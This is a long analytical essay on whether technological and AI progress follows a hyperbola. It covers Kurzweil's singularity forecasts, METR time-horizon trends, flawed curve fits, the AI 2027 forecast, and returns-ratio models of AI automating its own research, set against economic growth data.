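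AI Impacts finds it unclear why the singularity should require a billion times human capacity, when machines that only equalled it would probably already be disruptive. A threshold of a million times would bring the date forward by about four years. The calculation also requires computing per dollar to grow a billionfold in about 13 years, doubling every five months. Even the 2001 curve doesn't rise that fast before 2045.

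The 2029 date is for a machine that passes the Turing test, in which a judge converses with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Passing the test takes software as well as hardware. In 2006 Kurzweil expected that within about twenty years researchers would work out how several hundred regions of the brain process information, and that programmers could then imitate those regions. His reason was that the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were doubling about every year. But AI Impacts points out that he never converts this growth into years of progress towards working software, so the argument doesn't establish that the software would be ready when the hardware was.

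Kurzweil said that errors in his estimate of the brain's computing capacity hardly matter, because they shift the dates by only a few years. This is correct on the 2001 curve, where computing per dollar grows tenfold in about three years around 2023, so a tenfold error shifts a date by about three years. If growth is slower, the same error shifts the date further.

Computing per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil projected. Letters from Prometheus' *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) compares the projection in *The Singularity Is Near* with data in its 2024 sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. By Kurzweil's own figures, $1,000 bought about 10^14 calculations per second in 2023, a hundredth of what he had projected. Reaching 10^26 by 2045 would require computing per dollar to double about 40 times in 22 years, or once every six and a half months. The newsletter's forecast for 2045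 is 10^19 at most, and more probably 10^15 or 10^16. At the more probable pace, a tenfold error in the estimate of the brain's computing capacity would shift any date based on it by eleven years or more.

The growth of the world's total computing capacity is more favourable to Kurzweil, at least up to 2007. Letters from Prometheus cites estimates by Martin Hilbert and Priscila López that capacity grew 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold from 1993 to 2000 and 130-fold from 2000 to 2007. The doubling time therefore fell from about 16 months to 12. If this acceleration continued to the mid-2040s, capacity would reach Kurzweil's total. But capacity can grow because people spend more on computers as well as because computers get cheaper, and that spending can't outgrow the economy indefinitely.

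Kurzweil's shorter-range predictions have often been right about the direction of change and wrong about its speed. Volunteers from LessWrong, an online forum, judged 42 percent of 172 predictions he had made for 2009 to be true, and 24 percent of 105 predictions for 2019. Many of the predictions that failed for 2009 had come true by 2020.

### Is information technology faster than exponential?

Kurzweil often used "exponential" loosely, which made his claims hard to test. MIRI's *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014) describes his dispute with Ilkka Tuomi, who had questioned whether computing trends were strictly exponential. Kurzweil answered as if Tuomi had called them linear. He wrote that if Tuomi were right, two computers he had used "never really existed". One, which he used at MIT in 1967, cost several million dollars and ran 250,000 instructions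 per second. The other, which he had recently bought for $2,000, ran a billion instructions per second. If the older machine cost $3 million, computing per dollar had grown about six-million-fold, an average of one doubling every year and a half. But an average from two machines can't show whether the doubling time stayed the same, shortened or fluctuated, which was Tuomi's question.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, tested whether growth in information technology is superexponential, using six long series on the storage, transmission and processing of information. Five of the series go back to the nineteenth century. In all six, they could reject a constant growth rate with statistical significance, but they could not reject superexponential growth.

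This supports Kurzweil's observation that doubling times had shortened, although failing to reject a hypothesis is weaker than confirming it. It doesn't establish a date for a singularity, because a double exponential is also superexponential but stays finite at every date. A test can also reject a constant rate if the rate changed only once, for example when electronic machines replaced mechanical ones. Maren (2011), in a blog post in *Going Beyond Moore's Law*, took the result as proof that Kurzweil was right about faster-than-exponential growth, but noted that Nagy and colleagues distinguish a mathematical singularity from a technological one. The later shortfall in computing per dollar shows that even a century of shortening doubling times guarantees little about the next two decades.

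### Allen's complexity brake

Cheaper hardware does not by itself produce the software for intelligence. This was the central point of an essay that Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen wrote with Mark Greaves for *MIT Technology Review* in 2011. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* (2015) sets out the argument. Programmers could get the software by understanding the brain in detail, by copying a brain, or by building an intelligence from scratch. Allen thought all three unlikely by 2045. Copying a brain would still require understanding it, because even a perfect scan is useless to someone who doesn't know how the scanned parts behave.

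His main reason was what he called the complexity brake. As scientists learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories to make further progress. Kling's *The Complexity Brake* reprints a passage in which Allen and Greaves contrast the brain with a computer, which has billions of identical transistors. They wrote that evolution has refined every structure in the brain individually, and that researchers find more variation the closer they look. Kling, an economist, thinks the same is true of cancer and macroeconomics. One of his readers objected that a theory can also remove complexity, as Newton's did for the motion of the planets.

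Kurzweil replied that the brain can't be as intricate as Allen supposed, because the genome doesn't contain enough information to specify every circuit separately. He had already used this argument in 2006, when he put the compressed size of the genome at 30 to 100 million bytes. A hundred trillion connections must therefore come from a much shorter set of instructions that the growing brain applies repeatedly. This is a good answer to the claim that evolution designed every circuit individually, but it doesn't help much in estimating how long the research will take, since a short set of instructions can be very hard to discover and much of an adult's brain comes from experience.

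AI developers took the third route, training large networks on text and other data with little reliance on detailed knowledge of the brain. The progress that followed therefore did not depend on whether Kurzweil was right about scanning or Allen was right to doubt neuroscience. Allen also claimed that AI research was not improving exponentially, which was difficult to assess at the time. AI Impacts wrote that settling the disagreement would take better measures of progress in AI, and such measures now exist.

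### METR's time horizons

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a system can complete. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and records how long they take. An AI system then attempts each task several times. Success becomes less likely as tasks get longer, so METR fits a falling S-shaped curve to the results and finds the task length at which the system would succeed half the time, called its 50 percent time horizon. A system with a two-hour horizon can do about half of the tasks that take a person two hours. The two hours are the person's time, and AI systems are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

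METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives a horizon of 3.5 minutes for the first version of GPT-4, an hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. METR had just enlarged and revised its set of tasks, so it could compare doubling times under the old and new sets.

| Models released | Doubling time, original 170 tasks | Doubling time, revised 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
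| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same in both columns partly because METR kept its old estimates for models released before 2023. In the other two rows, the revision shortened the doubling time by about a fifth, although most of the AI systems were the same. It lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35 and 57 percent and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55 percent, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. A forecaster who extrapolates this trend over several years would therefore get quite different dates from two reasonable sets of tasks.

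Human times for the hardest tasks are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, METR timed people on only five and estimated the rest. The resulting range for Claude Opus 4.5 is 170 to 729 minutes.

The horizon does not translate directly into economic effects. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, and the people it timed knew as little about the surrounding project as a new employee would. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of current results, reports that AI systems do worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result instead of running an automatic test. METR found similar exponential trends in other kinds of work, but the horizons differed greatly.

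### Continuous acceleration or one change of speed

The doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days come from overlapping periods, each of which includes the next, so they don't by themselves show that the doubling time kept shortening. A single speed-up at the beginning of 2024 would give the same order, because a later starting date leaves out more of the slow years.

Comparing successive models avoids the overlap. The horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to 214 minutes for GPT-5 in August, a rate of doubling every 89 days. It then rose to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 in November, a rate of doubling every 188 days. METR put Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, which implies a doubling about every two months. Each estimate has a wide margin of error, so these differences may be mostly noise, and they don't show the doubling time steadily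 shortening.

Later estimates also do not show the doubling time continuing to shrink. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute in May 2026, gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's horizon at 80 percent success. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gave roughly four months. Both figures are longer than the 89 days in METR's January table, whereas we would expect shorter ones if the doubling time had kept shrinking. The estimates cover different periods, and the first uses a stricter success rate, so they do not prove a slowdown.

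One explanation for the faster pace since 2024 is that developers began to spend much more on reinforcement learning, in which a system practises tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year* (2026), argues that growth will probably slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable fraction of all computing. With a constant total budget, raising its share from 1 to 50 percent increases spending on it fiftyfold, but after that the spending can at most double. This one-time increase would resemble the fall in death rates during the demographic transition. The post still takes the current pace to suggest that artificial general intelligence might be about three years away.

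METR's measurements may not settle the matter, because its tasks are nearly too easy for the best systems. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a system completes almost every task, the estimate of the task length at which its success rate would fall to half depends only on the shape of the fitted curve. METR could therefore miss an acceleration or a slowdown above 16 hours.

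The Epoch Capabilities Index, produced by the research institute Epoch AI, combines results from many tests into one score. The score works much like an Elo rating, so a steady gain in points is comparable to exponential growth in the time horizon. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch found that the best score rose about 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90 percent faster than before. A later analysis, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024.

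The most recent scores are close to that line. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra reached 167 in September 2026, a gain of about 16 points a year. A single increase in speed in 2024 therefore describes the index better than continuous acceleration does. In the growth equation, this looks like B = 0 at a higher rate than before. But the evidence covers only about two and a half years, so a small positive B could easily go undetected.

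### Fitting hyperbolas to AI data

When METR introduced the time horizon in March 2025, it fitted a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola to the results for models released since early 2019. It reports that the exponential fitted much better than the other two. It also rejected a logistic curve, because the data showed no slowdown and small changes in the data would produce very different ceilings. This comparison is only weak evidence about acceleration since 2024, because most of the models on the faster trend had not yet been released.

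Later in 2025, after METR had measured GPT-5, a LessWrong contributor published the opposite result. His hyperbola with B = 0.5 had a total squared error of 0.21, against 1.29 for an exponential, and he suggested that people might need to expect a singularity sooner. Another contributor found from the code that the two curves had been fitted by different methods.

The program fitted the hyperbola by minimising squared errors in the time horizons themselves, which gives most of the weight to recent models. A 10 percent error is 12 minutes for a two-hour horizon but only 12 seconds for a two-minute one, so the first counts 3,600 times as much when squared. The program fitted the exponential by minimising errors in the logarithms of the horizons, which gives both errors the same weight. The comparison then used errors in the original values, so it penalised the exponential for missing points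 that its fit had given no extra weight.

When the second contributor fitted both curves to the original values, the exponential's error fell to 0.11, about half the hyperbola's. When both were fitted to the logarithms of the values, the hyperbola again did much worse. The first contributor agreed he had made a mistake and corrected his post.

The correction removed the evidence for a hyperbola, but extrapolating the exponential is still unreliable. In the same analysis, a double exponential fitted almost as well and predicted much faster growth. An S-curve fitted slightly better, helped by an extra parameter, and predicted much slower growth.

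In 2026, Cam Pedersen parodied this procedure in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* by fitting hyperbolas to five series: scores on MMLU (a multiple-choice test of general knowledge), the number of tokens (pieces of text) a dollar buys, the intervals between major model releases, the share of code written with the AI assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI. For each series, he tried many dates for the singularity and looked for one that fitted better than earlier and later dates.

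Only the count of papers had a best-fitting singularity date, which was in 2034. For the other four measures, the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future, until the hyperbola was practically a straight line. Pedersen noticed that in such cases the "singularity date" is just the latest date the fitting program is allowed to try. He later corrected three wrong MMLU scores, but the forecast did not change at all because MMLU had no influence on it.

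He concluded that machines were improving at a constant rate while people's excitement about them was accelerating. The conclusion about machines doesn't follow, because much of the result depended on his choice of scales. An MMLU score and a share of code can't exceed 100 percent, so neither could become infinite however fast AI improved. He had only two figures for Copilot, and a hyperbola with two adjustable numbers can fit any two points perfectly. He also took the logarithm of tokens per dollar before fitting it, which turns exponential growth into a straight line. The curve fitted to the number of papers becomes infinite in 2034. Nobody expects infinitely many papers, and a field can attract more of them because it is fashionable, so a precise date can easily come from something that has little to do with what machines can do.

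### The curve in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over AI research within a few years. The forecast behind it, by Eli Lifland and others, relied partly on extending the trend in METR's time horizons until AI systems could do the work of the best programmers. The forecasters gave some weight to an exponential, and nearly as much or more to a curve on which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

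If the first doubling takes 4 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before, an infinite series of doublings takes 4/(1 − 0.9) = 40 months. If each is 15 percent shorter, the total is 4/(1 − 0.85), or about 27 months. These are hyperbolas with B of about 0.15 and 0.23, because the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^B with each doubling. The table compares them with an exponential and a gentler hyperbola.

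| Each doubling shorter by | B | Doublings after 12 months | Doublings after 24 months | Singular date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 3.0 | 6.0 | none |
| 5% | 0.07 | 3.2 | 7.0 | 80 months |
| 10% | 0.15 | 3.4 | 8.7 | 40 months |
| 15% | 0.23 | 3.7 | 14.2 | about 27 months |

After a year, the fastest curve is 0.7 of a doubling ahead of the exponential, so its horizon is about 1.6 times as long. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 alone spans a factor of more than four, so a year of measurements can't reliably distinguish the exponential, which never becomes infinite, from a curve that becomes infinite little more than a year later.

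In June 2025 the pseudonymous writer titotal, a physicist, published a long critique of the forecast. One of titotal's main objections was that the shrinking doubling times make the horizon infinite at a finite date, so the model's dates hardly depend on what AI systems can do at the start. Suppose a system has a horizon of one hour and must reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work. This takes 11 doublings, or 27 months if the first takes 4 months and each later one is 10 percent shorter than the one before. A system with a horizon of 3.6 seconds, a thousandth as long, needs ten more doublings but reaches 2,000 hours after 36 months. It is only 8 months behind because both systems must finish before the same date. If every doubling took 4 months, it would be 40 months behind.

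titotal also thought that the forecasters had given too little reason for choosing this curve. METR's data are compatible with several others, and a computer simulation that draws thousands of values for the starting horizon and doubling time doesn't make the shape of the curve any more certain.

Lifland accepted some of the criticisms and revised the model, but defended the idea that each doubling of the time horizon would take less time than the last. He argued that going from one-day to two-day tasks may require new skills such as planning, while someone who can manage a one-year project probably has most of the skills needed for a two-year project. He also argued that an AI system that could match people at tasks of any length would have an infinite time horizon. An exponential never reaches infinity, so if such a system is possible, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially.

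This argument about the measure is sound, but a system could have an infinite horizon without being reliable. If its success rate levelled off at 51 percent however long the task, its 50 percent horizon would be infinite, although it would fail at almost half of its tasks. As with Ord's example of the mean time between failures, the infinity comes from the scale. The argument also doesn't indicate when the doublings will begin to shorten or by how much. The horizon would become infinite after 40 months if each doubling were 10 percent shorter than the last, but after 400 months if each were 1 percent shorter, and Lifland's reasons are equally consistent with both.

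## Models of AI speeding up AI research

A curve fitted to time horizons extrapolates from earlier measurements without modeling what caused them. Some researchers instead model a cause by assuming that AI systems will do the research that produces better AI systems, and calculate how fast this loop would run. I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an "intelligence explosion" rests on the same loop. Predicting a date from the loop requires knowing how much each round improves the systems and how long each round takes.

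### Solomonoff's four years

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff put numbers on both, in a calculation that Ord retells. Suppose that computers double in speed every two years and that AI systems then take over the research behind this improvement. After one doubling the AI researchers think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year. The one after that takes six months, and

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4

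Computers therefore become infinitely fast at the end of year four. Their speed follows a hyperbola with B = 1, because its growth rate rises in proportion to the speed itself.

The roboticist Hans Moravec later asked how quickly the machines have to improve for such a sum to be finite. If the first round takes two years and the machines working on round n are n times as fast as the first ones, the rounds last 2, 1, ⅔ and ½ years, and so on. Ten rounds take almost 6 years, a hundred take about 10 and a million take about 29. The total grows without limit, so there is no singular date. If the machines in round n are instead n² times as fast, all the rounds together take only about 3.3 years. A speed-up only slightly greater than n is enough to make the total finite, since n × (log n)² does so, although n × log n does not.

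Both men assumed that every round needs the same amount of research. Ord objects that Moore's law has needed more and more researchers and money to continue. If the research needed for each doubling also doubled, faster researchers would only keep up with it, and every doubling would still take two years. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* identifies the key issue in Good's thesis as the return on intelligence reinvested in producing more intelligence.

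### The returns ratio

Economists already had an equation for research that gets harder. It comes from the semi-endogenous growth model, which Charles Jones introduced in 1995 and in which researchers produce ideas while further ideas become harder to find:

dx/dt = c·E^λ·x^(1−β)

Here x is the level of technology, E is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much more a larger research force produces. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress, for example because they duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, the percentage growth rate falls as x rises. In Jones's model, growth continues because the population keeps growing and supplies more researchers.

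To apply this to AI, let x be the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI work a given set of chips can do. When x doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. If AI systems do all the research, effort is proportional to software efficiency, so E = k·x for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dx/dt = c·k^λ·x^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with B = λ − β. Each doubling of software multiplies research output by 2^λ and the difficulty of further progress by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, each doubling takes less time than the one before.

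Researchers usually combine λ and β into the returns ratio, r = λ/β. The feedback exponent is then B = β(r − 1), so the model has a singular date when r is above 1. Researchers can estimate r from the period when people did the research. If effort and software both grew at steady rates, r is the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, r is 2 if software doubled twice for every doubling of effort.

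Ord points out that the equation includes growth in the quantity of AI labour but not in its intelligence. He regards the equation as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent. But unlimited labour of today's kind might still fail at tasks whose results nobody has a clear way to score, because much recent progress has relied on automatic scoring.

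### The working paper of September 2026

Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and twenty co-authors applied this model in a working paper for a University of Cambridge programme on AI policy. They argue that fully automating AI research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now work on the most advanced AI, and might compress years of progress into months. The co-authors include neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The paper is dated 28 September 2026, according to *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

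Its evidence for r comes from the history of three subfields of AI research, according to 董静 (Dong Jing)'s Chinese business news article *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*. The central estimates range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, give the values behind the paper's main calculation, λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, which make r about 1.39 and B 0.39.

Chan and colleagues start with a doubling time of 4.5 months for software. At B = 0.39, each doubling takes 2^−0.39, or about 0.76, times as long as the one before. After nine doublings, which take about seventeen months, software is 512 times as efficient and progress is about eleven times as fast as at the start. A year's worth of progress at the old pace then takes about five weeks. Nine is the smallest whole number of doublings that makes progress at least ten times as fast. If the doublings continued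 without limit, infinitely many would occur within nineteen months of the start.

The table repeats the calculation for other values of r, keeping β at 1.01 and the first doubling at 4.5 months. The top and bottom rows use the ends of a 90 percent interval for r that the working paper cites from one estimate.

| r | B | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Nine doublings take | Singular date |
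|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 | −0.28 | 1.21 | 98 months | none |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 41 months | none |
| 1.2 | 0.20 | 0.87 | 25 months | month 34 |
| 1.39 | 0.39 | 0.76 | 17 months | month 19 |
| 1.9 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 9.6 months | month 9.6 |
| 2.09 | 1.10 | 0.46 | 8.4 months | month 8.4 |

The same estimate is therefore compatible with both an explosion in less than a year and progress that slows from the start. Even an exact value of r would not determine the date, because halving both λ and β leaves r at 1.39 but halves B, which moves the date from month 19 to month 36.

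The value of λ deserves more attention than r. At λ = 1.40, doubling the research force makes progress 2.6 times as fast, but Ord describes λ as at most 1 because extra researchers get in one another's way. With λ = 1 and β = 1.01, r is 0.99 and there is no singular date. The central case has a singular date only because it assumes increasing returns to research effort, so that assumption needs a justification. One possible justification is that better software makes AI researchers more capable as well as more numerous.

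The hyperbola also depends on research keeping a constant share of the AI workforce. Li and colleagues calculate that it becomes an exponential if companies divert 47 percent of that workforce to other work once software is ten times as efficient as today, and 85 percent once it is a thousand times as efficient. Diverting a constant share only delays the singularity.

Chan and colleagues treat the infinity as the point where their model breaks down, not as a prediction, and note that physical limits must eventually push r below 1. Their seventeen months begin at full automation, so the calculation gives no calendar date, though some experts expect full automation within a few years. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), they also caution that limited hardware, work that is hard to automate and diminishing returns to research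 could slow or prevent an explosion.

### Researchers without enough chips

AI research needs researchers to plan experiments and chips to run them. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) show how much the need for chips could matter, using growth rates of 0.85 for research labour, 1.3 for computing power and 1.1 for software efficiency. Dividing software growth by labour growth gives an r of about 1.3.

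But if computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third, effort grew at ⅔ × 1.3 + ⅓ × 0.85 = 1.15, which lowers r to 0.96. If AI researchers multiply while the number of chips stays the same, only labour grows. Doubling the researchers raises effort by just 26 percent, and the effective value of r falls to about 0.3. Software would keep improving, but each doubling would take much longer than the last.

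Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* counters that progress might keep accelerating despite the bottleneck, because better algorithms have historically made experiments and training runs more efficient. If every doubling of software efficiency halved the chips an experiment needs, the effective computing power for research would double along with labour. With Ho and Whitfill's growth rates, r would return to 0.96, too close to 1 to tell whether the loop accelerates. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much researchers can learn from experiments that use fewer chips. Ho and Whitfill propose measuring this directly, for instance by giving research projects randomly chosen amounts of computing power.

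### The time each round takes

In the equation for dx/dt, any improvement in software speeds up research immediately. Ord objects that a real feedback loop runs in rounds, because researchers have to find an improvement, build it into a new system and put that system to work. He calls the length of one round the generation time. In his analysis, whether a singular date exists depends mainly on how this time changes.

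Suppose each round adds x² to x, which is the stepwise version of a hyperbola with B = 1. Starting from 1, x goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million. If every round takes six months, x reaches 3.3 million after two and a half years and about 10 trillion after three. x grows far faster than exponentially, but it is finite at every date because only a finite number of rounds fit into any finite period and each adds a finite amount. In the continuous equation with the same numbers, x becomes infinite after six months, when it has only doubled in the stepwise version.

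Shrinking doubling times would mislead someone watching this process. In the fifth round, x doubles about every 17 days on average, and in the sixth, about every 8. The doubling time approaches zero, as on a hyperbola, although each round still takes six months.

In the opposite case, x gains only one unit per round, but each round takes half as long as the one before. If the first round takes six months, infinitely many rounds fit into a year, and x becomes infinite at the end of it. Ord proves that his stepwise model has a singular date only if the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Large gains per round therefore can't make up for rounds that don't shorten fast enough. He concludes that faster-than-exponential growth without a singular date is the normal outcome in this model, whereas it is a rare exception in the continuous models.

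He doubts that generation times can approach zero. An AI system might redesign the software tools around it in seconds, but training a new model takes months, and developing a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The fast cycles would soon run out of improvements if nothing else changed. He therefore expects some minimum generation time, which would limit growth to an exponential, though perhaps a very fast one.

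Suppose, for example, that software doubles once per round, the first round takes six months, and each later round is 10 percent shorter. Infinitely many rounds would take 60 months in total, so the calculated singularity is five years away. Now suppose that no round can be shorter than one month. The loop reaches this limit after about 50 months and 17 doublings, then continues at one doubling a month, reaching 27 doublings by month 60. Growth has therefore stopped accelerating ten months before the calculated date. The shortening of rounds is a one-time change, and growth resembles a hyperbola while it lasts.

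Li and colleagues reach a similar result by adding a fixed deployment delay to the working paper's model, so that the size of the research force depends on the software that existed some months earlier. With a three-month delay, existing software determines the research force for the next three months, so progress over those months is finite. The same is true of every later three-month period, however large r is. At r = 1.39, the number of doublings achieved so far eventually doubles about every 6.4 months.

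The delay makes a large difference well before any point at which growth would become infinite. Suppose that growth starts at a rate that would double software in 4.5 months. If growth accelerates continuously and without delay, nine doublings take about 15 months, a little less than the 17 months Chan and colleagues get by holding growth constant within each doubling. With a three-month delay, and a constant research force up to the start, solving the equation numerically gives about 31 months. After those nine doublings, progress is about two and a half times as fast as at the start, compared with eleven times as fast without the delay.

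This result holds only if the whole effect of better software on research is delayed. AI systems that improved their own tools within hours would add a second, faster loop, which the proof doesn't cover. Even without a singular date, progress could be too fast to manage. Ord gives the example of AI systems that make research ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve. A decade of progress at the human pace would then happen every year.

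### Random improvements

The models so far assume that research progresses smoothly. In Li and colleagues' model, improvements arrive at random, and their average rate rises with software efficiency in the same way as in the working paper. Each improvement multiplies efficiency by a fixed factor. Whether the model has a singular date still depends on whether r is above 1, but randomness turns that date into a range of possible dates. The table gives their results for B = 0.39, with the same average rate of progress at the start.

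| Size of each improvement | Average singular date | 90 percent range | Improvements needed to detect acceleration | Average time left at detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | month 16.7 | months 15.5 to 17.9 | 130 | 10 months |
| 10 percent | month 17.0 | months 13.4 to 21.0 | 30 | 5.6 months |
| Doubling | month 19.0 | months 9.7 to 31.9 | 9 | 1.7 months |
| Tenfold | month 25.2 | months 6.9 to 57.0 | 5 | 0.3 months |

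If progress consists of many small improvements, good and bad luck average out and the range of likely dates is narrow. If it depends on a few large improvements, the date is uncertain by years even for someone who knows every number in the model.

This uncertainty shrinks in absolute terms as the date approaches, but stays the same relative to the expected remaining time. After each improvement, the rest of the process is a sped-up copy of the whole, with every expected wait shorter by the same factor. If each improvement is a doubling, the standard deviation of the remaining time is always 37 percent of its average. That is 7 months when the expected remaining time is 19 months, and 11 days when it is one month.

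Not knowing r makes the singular date far more uncertain. For illustration, Li and colleagues choose a distribution for r that matches the interval from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74 percent probability that r is above 1 and a singular date exists. If the date exists, its median is 17 months after full automation, with a 15 percent chance that it is more than five years away and a 7 percent chance that it is more than ten. The probability of longer waits falls so slowly that the average wait is infinite, even though every possible wait is finite. The longest waits come from values of r barely above 1. The average is therefore useless as a forecast, and forecasters should report the median together with the probability that no singular date exists.

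The last two columns of the table show how soon an observer could tell accelerating progress from steady progress. The observer records when each improvement arrives and decides once, with at most a 5 percent chance of error either way. The observer can tell sooner when improvements are small, because 130 of them are enough to show a rising rate and arrive in under seven months on average. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine, which take an average of 17 months to arrive. By then progress is already about eleven times as fast.

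Real observers would do worse, because the test assumes that they know the starting rate, how much each improvement would speed up the next, and that any acceleration began with the first recorded improvement. Li and colleagues suggest, but have not proved, that observers who don't know the starting rate need about 1.6 times as many improvements.

Real improvements are also hard to count. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by one of its models, grouped into 372 families of related results. A day later it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The release could be counted as 719 advances, as 372, or as only the results that turn out to matter to other mathematicians.

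### What the laboratories have measured

Observers disagree about whether the growing use of AI in AI research means Good's loop has begun. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), some see the early stages of the loop, while others see tools in a process that people still run, comparable to the change from machine code to modern programming languages.

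According to Anthropic figures reported by GovAI, AI systems completed 26 percent of the company's internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent five months earlier. 董静 reports that AI systems wrote over 80 percent of the company's approved code in May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. These are Anthropic's measurements of its own work, and the company notes in its September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings behind the 26 percent.

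Research speed does not rise in proportion to the share of work that AI systems do. If they did 26 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would be 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. At 90 percent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from automating the last few percent, which are presumably the hardest to automate. The rise from 1 to 26 percent is therefore better evidence of how soon full automation might come than of what would happen afterwards. The speedup is smaller if some of the AI systems' work is on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done.

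Li and colleagues report, from OpenAI's own account, that by mid-August 2026 the company's coding agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of its human researchers. Researchers were also running more experiments and giving the agents more complex tasks. But OpenAI had acquired more computing power over the same period, which would have increased the number of experiments anyway. People also still had to steer the work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that people intervened in over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours.

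Neither company's figures measure r or B, but they allow a rough check. If an agent's workday were worth as much as a person's, OpenAI's research force, including agents, would be 4.1 times as large as its human staff. With λ = 1.40, its research would be about seven times as fast as with people alone. Yet the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra on the Epoch Capabilities Index was close to the trend since 2024. Either an agent's workday is worth far less than a person's, or most of the extra work had not yet reached a released model.

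## Modern growth statistics, market prices and expert forecasts

Faster AI research would affect most people only once it changed the wider economy, and growth in the leading economies has not accelerated for a long time. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that U.S. growth has been stable at roughly 2 percent a year for 150 years. At that rate, income per person rises about twentyfold in 150 years. If income had followed a hyperbola with Roodman's exponent of 0.55, that rise would have lifted the growth rate about fivefold, to about 10 percent a year.

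If growth holds steady at 2 percent a year, the singularity predicted with the same exponent is always 91 years away. A forecaster in 1876 would have predicted it for 1967, and a forecaster today would predict it for 2117.

Roodman fitted his curve to world output, whose growth sped up until the 1960s, partly because population growth accelerated and poorer countries began to catch up. But the richest countries produce most new technology, so if wealth speeds up technology as strongly as his model implies, the effect should be visible there.

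### Research effort and its results

Steady growth has required more and more research. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) compared research effort with its results in various industries, products and firms in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* They found that effort rose substantially while results per researcher fell sharply. In their best-known case, Moore's law, doubling chip density at the usual pace takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) puts the decline in the semiconductor industry's research productivity at about 6.8 percent a year.

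Density doubled every two years, or grew by about 35 percent a year, while research effort grew by about 6.8 percent a year. The returns ratio r, which divides the first growth rate by the second, is therefore about 5, and each doubling took about 15 percent more research than the one before. With the same increase per doubling, Solomonoff's computers would become infinitely fast after 4.7 years instead of four. Ideas can therefore get harder to find without ruling out a singular date, provided that machines do the research.

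The figures for the whole economy are much less favourable. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses values from Bloom and colleagues equivalent to λ = 1 and β = 3, so r is one third. With these values, research effort must rise eightfold each time productivity doubles to keep productivity growth steady. The contrast with chips comes largely from the choice of measure, because doubling a chip's density is a far smaller achievement than doubling what an economy can produce from the same workers and machines.

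Clancy's *Innovation gets (mostly) harder* reviews further evidence that technological improvement takes more and more research across varied fields. The blog Nintil points out that Bloom and colleagues assume progress continues at its usual pace and measure the increasing research effort it takes, rather than asking whether progress has slowed.

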